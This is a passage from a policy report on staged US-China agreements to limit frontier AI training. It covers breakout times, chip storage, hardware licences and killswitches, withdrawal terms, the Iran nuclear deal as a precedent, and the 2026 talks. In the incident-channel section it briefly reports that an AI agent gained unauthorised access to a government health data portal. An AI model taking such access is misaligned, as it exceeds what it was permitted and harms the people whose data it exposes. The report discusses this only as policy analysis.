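| Admitting monitors | Its privacy from then on | Whatever the monitors have already learned |
| Declaring locations | Nothing, unless it moves the chips | The secrecy of the sites |

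The state that gives information first is at a disadvantage if the bargain fails. Suppose the trailing state declares its data centres in January, the leading state accepts a cap in April, and the bargain collapses in July. The leading state lifts its cap the same day, having lost three months of larger training runs. But it will know where the trailing state's data centres are for as long as they are in use. To hide its chips again, the trailing state would have to build new data centres and move the chips without its rival noticing. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest one planned at gigawatt scale should take 12.

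The leading state can also permanently lose up to three months of its lead if its rival secretly kept training from April to July.

The two governments could exchange one permanent concession for another. For example, the leading state could deliver chips on the day its rival reveals its sites, since neither side could undo its step. But 50,000 H100s could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 58 days, so the chips would also make it easier for the trailing state to break its promises later. Offering future deliveries is safer. Under the Secure Chips Agreement that Belfield proposes, only states found to comply with its safeguards could buy the most advanced chips in large numbers. A state that broke the rules would lose later shipments but keep the chips it already had.

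### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a party would need, after abandoning an agreement, to reach the capability the agreement was meant to prevent. In nuclear policy, it usually means the time needed to make enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. For AI, the training-time formula gives a first estimate. The examples below assume the forbidden capability requires a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

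Other states have to notice the violation and stop it before that time runs out. If detection takes D days and a response takes R days, the agreement is safe only when

D + R < T

where T is the breakout time. The table assumes 30 days to detect a violation and 60 to respond. Its last column shows how the breakout time shrinks if training becomes three times as efficient within a year.

| Chips kept (H100-equivalents) | Breakout time | Time left after 90 days | Breakout time a year later |
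|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | None (the run ends 61 days too soon) | 10 days |
| 10,000 | 290 days | 200 days | 96 days |
| 1,000 | 8 years | More than 7 years | 2.6 years |

On these assumptions, a state could safely keep about 32,000 usable chips at the start. A year later, keeping even 10,000 would leave a margin of only six days.

Ninety days may be too long or too short. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a state accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. It must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Executive Council ordering a visit, so inspectors could arrive about a week after the complaint. But the council must order the visit by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites while its chips kept running.

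The simple formula also leaves out any work the state has already done. If it stopped a run at 80% and saved the model's weights, 100,000 chips could finish it in about six days. A state that had promised only not to use a finished model could break out as soon as it loaded the weights onto its chips. Monitors therefore need to know what weights each side has kept, and that is much harder to check than the number of chips.

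Other omissions make the estimate too short. Developers often need experiments and repeated attempts before a large run succeeds, and a state that has dispersed its chips or staff must first bring them back together. The time needed also depends on the target. 10,000 chips would take only three days to pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, but the resulting model would probably be much less capable than one from a run 100 times as large.

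Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty leaves states with a short breakout time because it lets existing chips keep running. They think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them. They chose the more permissive version to preserve the benefits of existing AI, and they rely on verification and the threat of enforcement to compensate for the shorter breakout time.

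### Why a reversible promise may not convince

Governments have good reasons to prefer steps they can reverse. They may be wrong about their rival's honesty or about how dangerous AI is, and a country outside the agreement may catch up. But a rival learns little from a concession that a government can cancel overnight.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study the related problem of how the United States could convince other countries that it wouldn't use vastly superior AI to threaten their survival. Spending money to show good faith would do little, because the expense is the same whatever the state does later. An aggressive state may even have more reason to spend the money, since it gains more from keeping its rivals calm until it is ready. A public promise puts the state's reputation at risk, but losing that reputation may seem minor if breaking the promise brings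 overwhelming power.

They are more hopeful about costs that a state pays in advance and recovers by keeping its word, such as assets held in escrow. In the earlier condition for compliance, a deposit adds to what a cheat loses when caught. A forfeitable deposit worth 20 raises the largest safe step at the third stage from 57.6 to 72. But Patell and Guest warn that no realistic deposit may be large enough if AI promises its owner dominance over other states, and governments have little experience with such arrangements.

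The most convincing step, a "foreclosure guarantee," would make betrayal impossible. Destroying chips comes close, but only if the state can't quickly replace them. At the rate reported for the first half of 2026, Huawei ships about 3,200 AI chips a day, so it could replace 100,000 of its own chips in about a month if it supplied nobody else. Smuggled Nvidia chips would be much harder for China to replace. Destroying 100,000 chips could therefore have a nearly permanent effect or only a brief one, depending on which chips the state chose and whether monitors also watched the factories.

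Patell and Guest point out that a government may make a sincere commitment that becomes worthless after new leaders take over. This is a strong argument for building some of the restraint into equipment, where a new government can't cancel it with a signature.

### Sealed storage and third countries

Storage is the simplest compromise between switching chips off and destroying them. The owner puts its chips in a warehouse, and both governments fit seals and cameras. The owner can still break the seals, but its rival would find out, which reduces D in the inequality to almost nothing. R and the rest of the breakout time depend on how quickly the chips can be put back into use. This might take only days if they are stored next to an empty data centre, but longer if they are stored far away without their network equipment.

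Chips returned after long storage would be worth less relative to competitors' new ones. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar rises 49% a year, which implies that new chips would offer 2.2 times as much performance for the same money after two years. This gives the state with more stored chips a reason to object if the agreement lets factories keep producing.

Scher and colleagues mention the stronger option of moving important AI infrastructure to third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if the owner withdrew. The owner could presumably keep using the chips remotely, so it would lose much less than by destroying them. If it kept only 10,000 H100s at home, its breakout time would be 290 days, even with a million abroad.

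The host would need to be a country that both governments trusted and that could resist pressure from either. China would be very unlikely to accept an American ally, and the United States would object to a country that depended on China. The host might also use the chips, which would be enormously valuable, to bargain for favours. Splitting the chips between several hosts would reduce the damage if one proved unreliable, but each additional site would need its own security and monitors.

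### Expiring licences and shut-off switches

A lock inside each chip could work without anyone moving the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence that unlocks a chip for a set amount of computation. Once the chip has done that much computation, it shuts down or slows down until its owner gets another licence.

The size of the licence determines how much of a run a defector could complete. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s requires 10^21 operations per chip. A licence for 2.4 × 10^20 operations would last about a week under the usual assumptions. If the other government refused to renew it, the owner could complete less than a quarter of the run. The issuer would also have to prevent hoarding, because an owner could leave its chips idle, collect four more licences, and then complete the run without needing another.

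Engineers could probably build a weak version quickly. In April 2024, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* estimated that existing chips could support such licences within a year if they already had certain common security features. Someone with physical access to the chips could still attack them, though the equipment might be expensive and the attack hard to repeat on thousands of chips. A government has more money and time for such an attack than a smuggler. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that licences enforced by the hardware itself still need research. Scher and Thiergart describe a more precise system, in which a verifier approves each workload before the chip will run it, and estimate that it is two to five years away. This system might also require the verifier to see the owner's algorithms.

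A shut-off switch lets chips run until someone sends an order to stop. Scher and colleagues suggest that American and Chinese officials could install mutual killswitches, which would let either country permanently disable the other's monitored clusters. The owner might defeat a switch by blocking the order. An expiring licence avoids this problem because the chip stops when no renewal arrives, but a broken connection or a quarrel over renewal could shut down hospitals' and banks' AI services along with a forbidden training run.

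A permanent switch also gives a government that plans to break the agreement a reason to disable its rival's chips first and then train alone. Negotiators could reduce this danger by linking the two countries' switches so that using one triggers the other. They should also make the first shutdown temporary, because about four in ten alarms in the earlier inspection example were false, and a country would find it hard to forgive the permanent loss of its data centres over a false alarm.

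Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, see a mutual veto as a source of bargaining power for trailing states. They don't expect a state to use it often, but the threat alone might persuade the leader to slow down or share its technology. The veto is attractive to China but much less so to the United States, which has more chips at risk. Their larger proposal is that chips enforce a common set of rules, which changes only when all or most participating states sign an update. This would prevent a state from suddenly abandoning the agreement by rewriting the rules on its own chips.

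A state could still leave the agreement slowly by producing chips without the locks. Aarne and Petrie note that no country currently has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips, so this would take time, and other states could react. Unlocked chips made before the agreement would need separate monitoring. The worst outcome would be a hidden flaw that let one state unlock its own chips while the others remained bound. That state could then refuse to sign the update that fixed the flaw.

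One proposal for making sabotage harder is to give each chip two security processors, one from each bloc, and to lock the chip whenever the processors disagree. Inspectors would also test about one in every 1,000 finished devices, so a batch of 1,000 compromised devices would have a 63% chance of being exposed.

### Leaving the agreement

Most arms control treaties let a member leave after giving notice. The Washington Naval Treaty required two years' notice, START I six months and New START three months, according to Finke's survey. Withdrawals have often caused disputes. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although many members do not recognise its withdrawal. Russia suspended its participation in New START rather than withdrawing.

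The MIRI draft sets much stricter terms for leaving. A state may withdraw if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, but it must give 12 months' notice. During that year, it must help the other members confirm that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. It must hand over its monitored chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently unusable. Afterwards, other states could still use sabotage or military force if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say these demands go beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties.

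A nuclear power seems unlikely to surrender its chips because it wants to leave the agreement. A government that no longer trusted the agreement would probably ignore the withdrawal clause or cheat secretly. The notice period lengthens breakout time only for a state that obeys it, and a state with 100,000 working H100s could finish twelve 10^26 FLOP runs in a year. The clause might still help by making clear what counts as a violation. If chips start leaving a monitored site without the promised handover, other governments can act before the notice year is over.

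Finke recommends only four months' notice because he worries that a country outside the agreement might obtain enough chips to match the members. The members would then need to withdraw before that country could finish a data centre, and the quickest construction he found took four months. Such short notice is also fairly common, since 28% of the notice periods in a study of 86 international agreements were four months or less. If no outsider could realistically catch up, he would not include a withdrawal clause.

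Even without the exit clause, a state can sometimes withdraw under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances. Finke thinks an outsider overtaking the members might qualify. A clear exit clause still seems better than relying on this rule, particularly if a dispute over whether it applies would last longer than the training run.

An agreement may also end because it has succeeded. None of the treaties in Finke's survey specifies exactly what must happen before all its limits end. For AI, he proposes an initial period of five years in which a new organisation would work out when it is safe to relax the cap. If members could not agree on the organisation's conditions by then, they could extend the limits for two years or let them end. He expects the cap to rise gradually, but lowering it again would not remove a dangerous model that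 developers had already trained.

### The Iran nuclear agreement

The nuclear agreement with Iran combined several of these devices. Iran was enriching uranium, which can be used in power stations at low levels of enrichment and in bombs at around 90%. In November 2013, it reached an interim deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran stopped enriching above 5%, diluted or converted its 20% uranium, and gave inspectors daily access to its enrichment plants. In return, the six powers suspended some sanctions and released $4.2 billion of frozen oil revenue in instalments, some of which depended on progress with the dilution.

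Both sides largely kept this deal while they negotiated a fuller one, which they concluded in July 2015. Each instalment was small compared with what was in dispute, and the main sanctions stayed in place. Iran also kept its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, so it could have resumed its previous work if the talks had failed.

The 2015 agreement required Iran to do much more before it received the main benefits. Iran removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and stored them under international monitoring. It also sent around 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and poured concrete into the core of its Arak reactor, which could have produced plutonium. On 16 January 2016, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, confirmed that Iran had finished these steps. The United States and the European Union lifted their main nuclear sanctions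 the same day.

American officials claimed that these limits would extend Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year, for a decade. Breakout time is the time needed to produce enough uranium for one bomb, and it excludes the work of building the bomb. Critics replied that Iran could shorten it by quickly reinstalling its stored advanced centrifuges. President Obama acknowledged in 2015 that breakout time could fall almost to zero after about 13 years, as restrictions expired and Iran installed better centrifuges.

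A permanent member of the UN Security Council can normally veto a penalty against a friend, and the clause restoring sanctions, usually called snapback, was a way around this. Under Resolution 2231, any participant in the agreement could report a serious violation, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them lifted. A veto of that vote would therefore restore the sanctions. This is a clever model for handling a deadlock in an AI bargain, but 100,000 H100s could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in 29 days, before a penalty with the same delay took effect.

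### After the United States left

President Trump made the first major reversal in May 2018, when he abandoned the Iran nuclear agreement even though the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to its limits. The agreement was a political commitment with no withdrawal clause, and by November the United States had restored its sanctions. Iran had already shipped the uranium to Russia and filled the reactor core with concrete. The United States couldn't recover money that Iran had already received, but it could withdraw the continuing economic benefits much faster than Iran could rebuild what it had given up.

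Iran waited about a year, then began exceeding the limits in 2019 in small steps, which it said it would reverse if it got the promised economic relief. It began enriching to 60% in April 2021 and reduced inspectors' access. By 2024, American officials put its breakout time at one or two weeks. Iran could have removed its new centrifuges under a later deal, but its engineers would have kept what they had learned by running them. A country that restarts AI research after a pause would similarly keep any better methods it discovered, even if it accepted the old cap again.

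Snapback did not prevent this. The United States tried to use it in 2020, but most of the Security Council replied that it had given up that right by leaving the agreement. Britain, France and Germany still had the right, but the fast procedure was of little use while they hesitated for years, partly because they hoped to save the agreement. They used it in August 2025, less than two months before it would have expired. The old UN sanctions returned at the end of September, but Russia and China joined Iran in refusing to recognise them.

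By then, Israel and the United States had gone to war with Iran, bombing its nuclear sites in June 2025. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% before the attacks, while the 2015 agreement had capped enrichment at 3.67%. Inspectors had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June, the day the bombing began. The attacks give other governments a reason to fear that revealing a site could make it a target, though they do not show that the attackers used inspection findings to choose targets, since foreign intelligence agencies already watched Iran's main sites.

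A second war began in February 2026, and that June the United States and Iran signed a preliminary agreement to end it. According to the Associated Press's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026), the draft required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, while Washington would waive sanctions without ending them permanently. As before, the exchange was uneven, because a president can cancel a waiver immediately, while Iran would need working centrifuges and time to enrich diluted uranium again.

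Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said Iran's promise not to build a bomb would need "very strong" verification, according to Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026). He also expected inspectors to visit the enrichment plants under the interim deal, India TV News reported in *Iran nuclear sites to face UN checks soon* (2026). In *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verification Will Be 'Heavy Slog'*, former officials told Furlong that success would depend on how much access inspectors received.

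They had received very little by November. Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* reports that inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power station since February. The IAEA's board had referred Iran to the Security Council in September. The United States, Britain, France and Germany demanded immediate access, while Iran, Russia and China insisted that attacks and threats must end before inspections could fully resume. Iran also refuses to send its enriched uranium abroad under any deal with Washington, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*, although it accepted that step in 2015. Its experience since then may not be the only reason, but a government that has lost the benefits of one permanent concession is likely to demand more for the next.

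The four Western governments said inspectors had lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium for about 18 months. Inspectors may still be able to find and measure the material if they return, but a similar gap in monitoring at a data centre could be harder to repair. In 18 months, 10,000 unmonitored H100s could complete almost two runs of 10^26 FLOP. The draft treaty's rule that owners must switch off unverifiable chips should therefore take effect as soon as monitoring is lost, without waiting for proof of cheating.

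## Complete schedules proposed for the United States and China

A few papers try to arrange declarations, monitors, training limits and incentives into a complete schedule that the United States and China could follow. None of these schedules alternates transparency and restraint as closely as the theory recommends. They mostly put transparency first and restraint later, and one puts agreements with rivals last.

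### MIRI's six stages

Scher and colleagues accompany their draft treaty with a hypothetical six-stage schedule that "slowly builds from the current world to the agreement". Disclosure and pilot verification projects come first, and the main limits take effect together at stage four. The finished agreement would include the training ban and research restrictions described earlier.

This order resembles that of the Baruch Plan of 1946. The leading state sees its rival's chips and tests the monitoring before it gives up any capability. The trailing state also learns about the leader, but it has to wait until stage four for a limit on the leader's progress, which is probably what it wants most.

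A made-up example shows why the wait for restraint matters. Suppose each of three disclosures lowers the trailing state's payoff by 10, and the leading state's full restraint raises it by 60. Under one schedule, the trailing state makes all three disclosures before it gets any restraint. Under the other, the leading state delivers a third of its restraint, worth 20, after each disclosure. The bargain may collapse between any two steps, and neither side can recover what it has already given. The table shows the trailing state's expected gain under each schedule.

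| Chance of collapse between steps | Restraint after all three disclosures | Restraint after each disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16.6 | 19.7 |
| 30% | −1.3 | 6.9 |
| 50% | −10.0 | 0 |

At a 30% risk of collapse, the trailing state should reject the first schedule and accept the second, although both contain the same concessions. The second schedule also reduces the most it can lose from 30 to 10.

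The leading state would see this differently, because alternating would require it to start limiting itself after a single disclosure, when it could still check very little. MIRI's order makes sense if the limits are worthless without working verification, but a limit can begin before all of the verification is in place. The leading state could switch off some chips after the first disclosure, and inspectors could confirm this with equipment they already have.

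The other difficulty is time. If each of the first three stages took four months, the main limits would take effect only after a year. By then, the trailing state could have caught up with today's frontier, and models would be able to complete tasks eight times as long, on Anthropic's estimate. Scher and colleagues warn that delay makes it more likely that chips will spread or AI will start to speed up its own development, which could make monitoring impossible. Governments could shorten the delay by running the pilot projects now, before they agree to any limits.

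The schedule also has to bring in other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years. They expect the two countries to attract most other states and put pressure on the rest.

### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, published Plan A, a proposal for a joint American and Chinese regime with a year-by-year timeline to 2040. According to the summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A*, the two states would track 98.5% of AI chips through audited "whitesites" and open themselves to each other's scrutiny. AI would scale up rapidly in the early 2030s. In the mid-2030s, developers would pause at models as capable as human geniuses so that researchers could work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend. The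 developers would then deploy millions of these systems.

Plan A therefore also puts transparency first, but it would let both states develop AI far beyond the current frontier before the main restraint, as long as each could see what the other was doing. MIRI's treaty would stop them well below that frontier. Plan A should be easier for investors and both governments to accept, but it depends heavily on the pause. Somebody would have to recognise when models had reached the level of a human genius, and today's tests can't settle much simpler questions. Both governments would then have to stop after years of building ever more capable AI, just as it became most valuable.

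Tracking 98.5% of chips could still leave enough untracked for a large training run. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents in the spring of 2026. If the percentage applies to the world's stock, the missing 1.5% would be about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and anyone who controlled them all could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in about ten days. If the stock grew 2.6-fold in a year, as Epoch found that computing capacity recently did, the same percentage would be about 780,000. This is a worst case, because many different owners would hold the untracked chips. Still, a fixed percentage allows more untracked chips as the total grows, so a negotiator would do better to demand a limit on their number.

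The plan assumes that engineers need one to two years to develop verification that works without trust. This is close to the most optimistic view among the UN Scientific Advisory Board's experts and well below most of the other estimates. The plan also assumes that ten years will pass before developers can assemble computing power that nobody can track. If those ten years began in 2026, they would end around 2036, close to the planned pause. A delay of two or three years could leave the two governments trying to enforce their most important restraint after they had lost the ability to check it.

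The AI Futures Project also predicts economic growth above 150% a year, which would make an economy more than 15 times larger in three years. This growth would help give states a reason to keep the agreement only if breaking it could cause them to lose the growth.

Readers of Astral Codex Ten, a blog that discussed the plan, raised two further objections in the comments. One asked how the plan would change if AI progressed faster or slower than expected, which is a fair complaint about any schedule tied to calendar years. Another called the plan a wish list because it assumes that the United States makes only good decisions, and asked which president could ever put such a deal together. This reader thought it would have to be someone on the right, because only Nixon could have opened relations with China.

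### Belfield's agency and chip agreement

Belfield proposes the clearest exchange, in which a state may buy advanced chips only if it regulates its frontier developers and lets an international agency check that it does.

The plan starts with domestic regulation. Companies would send their own government a risk assessment before any frontier training run, then meaning one above roughly 10^26 FLOP. They would next strengthen their security, report regularly to auditors on how they use their largest data centres, and eventually need a regulator's approval before releasing a risky model. A company that refused would not be allowed to accumulate enough chips for a frontier run.

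An International AI Agency would gradually connect these national systems. Its phases begin with the first official tests of frontier models, followed by a network of national AI safety institutes. Governments would then develop common safeguards at AI summits, monitor compliance with them and finally try out audits and inspections of data centres. A separate agreement on chips would start with a registry and move on to random audits and on-chip security features. In its last phase, it would reinforce the agency's safeguards.

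This proposal has a real stage check, because certification decides whether a state may import chips. Unlike in the other proposals, the state gets capability in return for transparency, and nobody has to stop training. That would suit a trailing state short of chips, and it would help governments find out about dangerous training runs. It would do little to slow a race, because states that comply get chips that let them go faster.

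China also comes late in the plan. Belfield's fourth institution is a joint AI project between the United States and its allies, which would start as a pilot, grow, and absorb the remaining projects. The plan lists "agreements with adversaries" only after that. The network of safety institutes likewise included the United States, its allies and other partners, but not China. By the time Beijing received an offer, it would probably face a bloc with a larger lead. The United States could then demand more, but China would have had years of warning and a strong reason to use them to build its own chips.

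Belfield points out that the chip supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Between six and 59 manufacturers make each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the club of states that restricts nuclear exports, while many steps in chipmaking depend on one to three companies. The plan assumes that AI progress will keep coming mainly from more compute, and Belfield accepts that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would weaken the case for the plan. The plan may also be too slow, because Belfield expects these institutions to take years or decades to build.

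### Preparing without a schedule

Other proposals describe how to prepare for a bargain without saying when it should happen. Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026) summarises a paper from RAND, an American research organisation, that proposes five lines of effort on the premise that the United States benefits from keeping the option of working with China later. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the American government use its dialogue with China to draw up guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capability and to prepare verification measures. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to develop the technical capacity for verification together.

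Unlike a fixed timetable, this kind of preparation doesn't require anyone to predict when the politics will change. It is also less burdensome than a restraint. The danger is that preparation replaces the bargain, because a government can keep an option open for years without using it.

| Proposal | First steps | Main restraint | What has to be checked | What the trailing state gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
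| MIRI | Disclosure and pilot verification | Limits on both states at stage four of six | Chips and their use | A limit on the leader and an equal seat on the council |
| Plan A | Chip tracking and audited sites | A pause in the mid-2030s | That very few chips are untracked | A leader that also has to pause |
| Belfield | National rules, testing and a chip registry | Approval for risky runs and releases | Compliance with the agency's safeguards | Advanced chips and shared benefits |
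| RAND | Five lines of effort to keep options open | Left to later talks | Left to later talks | Left to later talks |

### What the trailing state would gain

Chips are the most obvious thing to offer China, since American export controls have made them scarce there. Regular deliveries would also give China more to lose by cheating. Suppose, in the earlier condition for compliance, that deliveries worth 15 raise the value of staying in the bargain from 80 to 95. At a detection chance of 0.5, the largest restraint China could safely promise rises from 36 to about 43. If Chinese factories improve until the deliveries are worth only 7.5, that maximum falls to about 39. The real benefit is smaller than these figures suggest, because the chips would also increase what China could gain by cheating.

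The promise of chips may already be losing its value as an inducement. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in November that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, and that it was ordering very few of them because it wanted to develop its own. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as adding that Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". If he is right on both points, Beijing is turning down better chips to avoid depending on Washington. A promise of future deliveries would then be unlikely to persuade it, unless the promise covered much better chips or was hard for Washington to cancel.

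Washington and Beijing have also been trading chip access for other things. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes a period of mutual de-escalation before May 2026. The United States eased controls on some AI chips, including the H200, and on mid-range chips and equipment, while China suspended its export controls on rare earths and other critical minerals until November. China therefore has something to withhold too. If American negotiators have already traded chip access for a steady supply of minerals, they will have less to offer in exchange for monitors in data centres.

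Shared benefits are a vaguer promise. Belfield's agency would enforce safeguards, but also promote research and share the gains from AI. Scher and colleagues suggest offering reluctant states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with sanctions if that fails. The offer might attract a small country that has no frontier developers. China already has good models, so access to someone else's is worth less to it, particularly if the provider can withdraw that access.

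The remaining option is for the United States, as the leader in AI, to limit its own capabilities. This is probably the main attraction of MIRI's treaty for China, and unlike a chip delivery, it doesn't require trust in American suppliers. It is also the offer that American politicians will find hardest to make.

### Objections to making a trade

Some critics think the United States should not exchange concessions with China at all. NIPP (2026), an American think tank on defence policy, argues that AI rules, particularly those China proposes, would probably disadvantage the United States more than China. It cites trade agreements, from which it says China has taken the benefits and then used its national power to prevent others from enforcing China's obligations, while its partners' own courts held them to theirs.

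This is a good argument against making concessions in advance. It is weaker against a bargain in which each concession follows a check, because such bargains are designed for sides that don't trust each other's courts. It also omits the opposite risk, that the United States withdraws while its partner is still complying, as it did from the Iran agreement.

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose a "modest, non-negotiated exchange of technical best practices" between the two governments on shared problems such as cybersecurity, weapons-related misuse and unreliable AI. Export controls, open-source policy and access to American models would be excluded. They also want delegations to combine senior officials with technical experts, and cite a 2024 meeting in Geneva that stalled.

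An exchange like this needs no stage checks, because neither side gives up anything it would want back. It could make both countries' AI safer even if relations deteriorated. But it can't solve the problem that staged bargains address, because a developer that cuts corners for fear of losing the race already knows what best practice is. Excluding export controls from the talks also removes the main thing the United States could offer in return for restraint. MacCarthy and Schonander would presumably accept that, since they don't want an arms-control deal.

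In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) also favours a limited approach, which he calls "AI safety in parallel" and describes as modest and pragmatic but vital. Judging by the name, each country would improve safety at home without making its efforts depend on the other's. If so, this would avoid the dispute over who goes first, but it would give neither government any assurance about what the other is doing.

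A different objection is that the American lead is itself a form of protection. Bessent has said that American laboratories need to keep their technological lead as the best defence against attackers using "dangerous" Chinese models. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel reported in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that cooperation is complicated because the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He thought the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship allows.

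McGuire's point is a serious problem for all of these schedules, because neither state will want to stop while it still hopes to win. An alarming incident could change that, and so could clear evidence that neither was gaining an advantage.

### What Chinese officials have said

China has publicly asked for equal treatment. After the September summit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi explained the principles on which the two presidents had agreed to base relations. According to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), he said fairness meant rejecting zero-sum competition and "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage". Reciprocity, he said, meant that neither side stood above the other and that each side's concerns received equal attention. He also said the United States should treat Chinese companies fairly.

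Wang was talking about the whole relationship, not AI in particular. Applied to AI, his principles would rule out a simultaneous freeze that preserved the American lead, and they are hard to reconcile with export controls. They would fit better with a cap that let China catch up to an agreed level. They are also consistent with the Global Times's complaint that Amodei's pacing plan was meant to keep China behind.

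Chinese officials have been consistently willing to talk. *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in May that the two countries needed to work together as the leading AI powers. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits that month's summit with making the discussion of AI more pragmatic even as competition intensified. Xi said in Washington that AI must develop under human control. None of these statements includes an offer to declare chips, admit monitors or limit training, so they are better evidence of interest in dialogue than in a staged bargain.

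### From Beijing to Washington

The 2026 talks began with the summit in Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Afterwards China announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that the announcement gave no date and that the United States had issued no similar statement. This difference remained when Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* discussed how to organise the talks and warned that disputes over access, verification and relative advantage could easily disrupt them.

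Officials held the first session in September as part of a round of trade talks in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports this from a briefing by China's commerce ministry, which gave no details of the discussion. If the same officials handle tariffs, minerals and AI, they can trade a concession in one area for one in another, which MacCarthy and Schonander want to avoid. A quarrel over tariffs could also interrupt the talks on AI.

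The presidents then met in Washington, and on 25 and 26 September both governments published what they had agreed. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) establishes a "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, as quoted in CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) describes the same dialogue and channel but calls the dialogue the China-US AI Dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

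The US and Chinese accounts of the dialogue differ slightly on its timing and also on its name. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House said the dialogue would meet by November, while Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) says the next round would take place in November. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but China's foreign ministry replied only that it "respects the US side's wording", in a statement quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

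This disagreement is harmless, but it shows how easily two official accounts of one conversation can differ. If two texts used different names for a class of forbidden training runs, inspectors would have nothing definite to check.

### The incident channel

The channel is the more concrete of the two results, because it could carry information that neither government would otherwise get. But according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House text gives no start date and does not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information the two sides would share.

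Experts who spoke to VOA filled in some of these gaps. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Australia has reported one such case, in which an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Triolo added that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree with the other on a threshold for passing the reports on.

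A warning's usefulness also depends on the evidence behind it. Suppose American officials discover that Chinese AI agents have broken into a power company, and think there is a 20% chance the attack was deliberate. If it was an accident, China would call to say so 90% of the time. If it was deliberate, China would still call and claim it was an accident 60% of the time. A call would then lower the chance of a deliberate attack only from 20% to 14%, while silence would raise it to 50%. If China also had to hand over the agents' activity records, and could fake them convincingly only 10% of the time, a call with good records would lower the chance to under 3%.

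So a hotline alone would mostly keep each side from taking the other's silence as a sign of guilt. To do much more, it would have to carry technical evidence, and each such exchange would be a small transparency concession. Triolo thinks whether the channel lasts depends on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. If they manage that, they could later use the same channel to clear up false alarms from monitoring equipment. A staged bargain would need a way to do this from its first check onwards.

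### The November meeting in Shenzhen

Expectations for the next exchange were modest. Early in November Bessent said he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in control. On 10 November Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, said officials had held technical-level talks but told reporters, "We don't have anything to announce on it," according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*.

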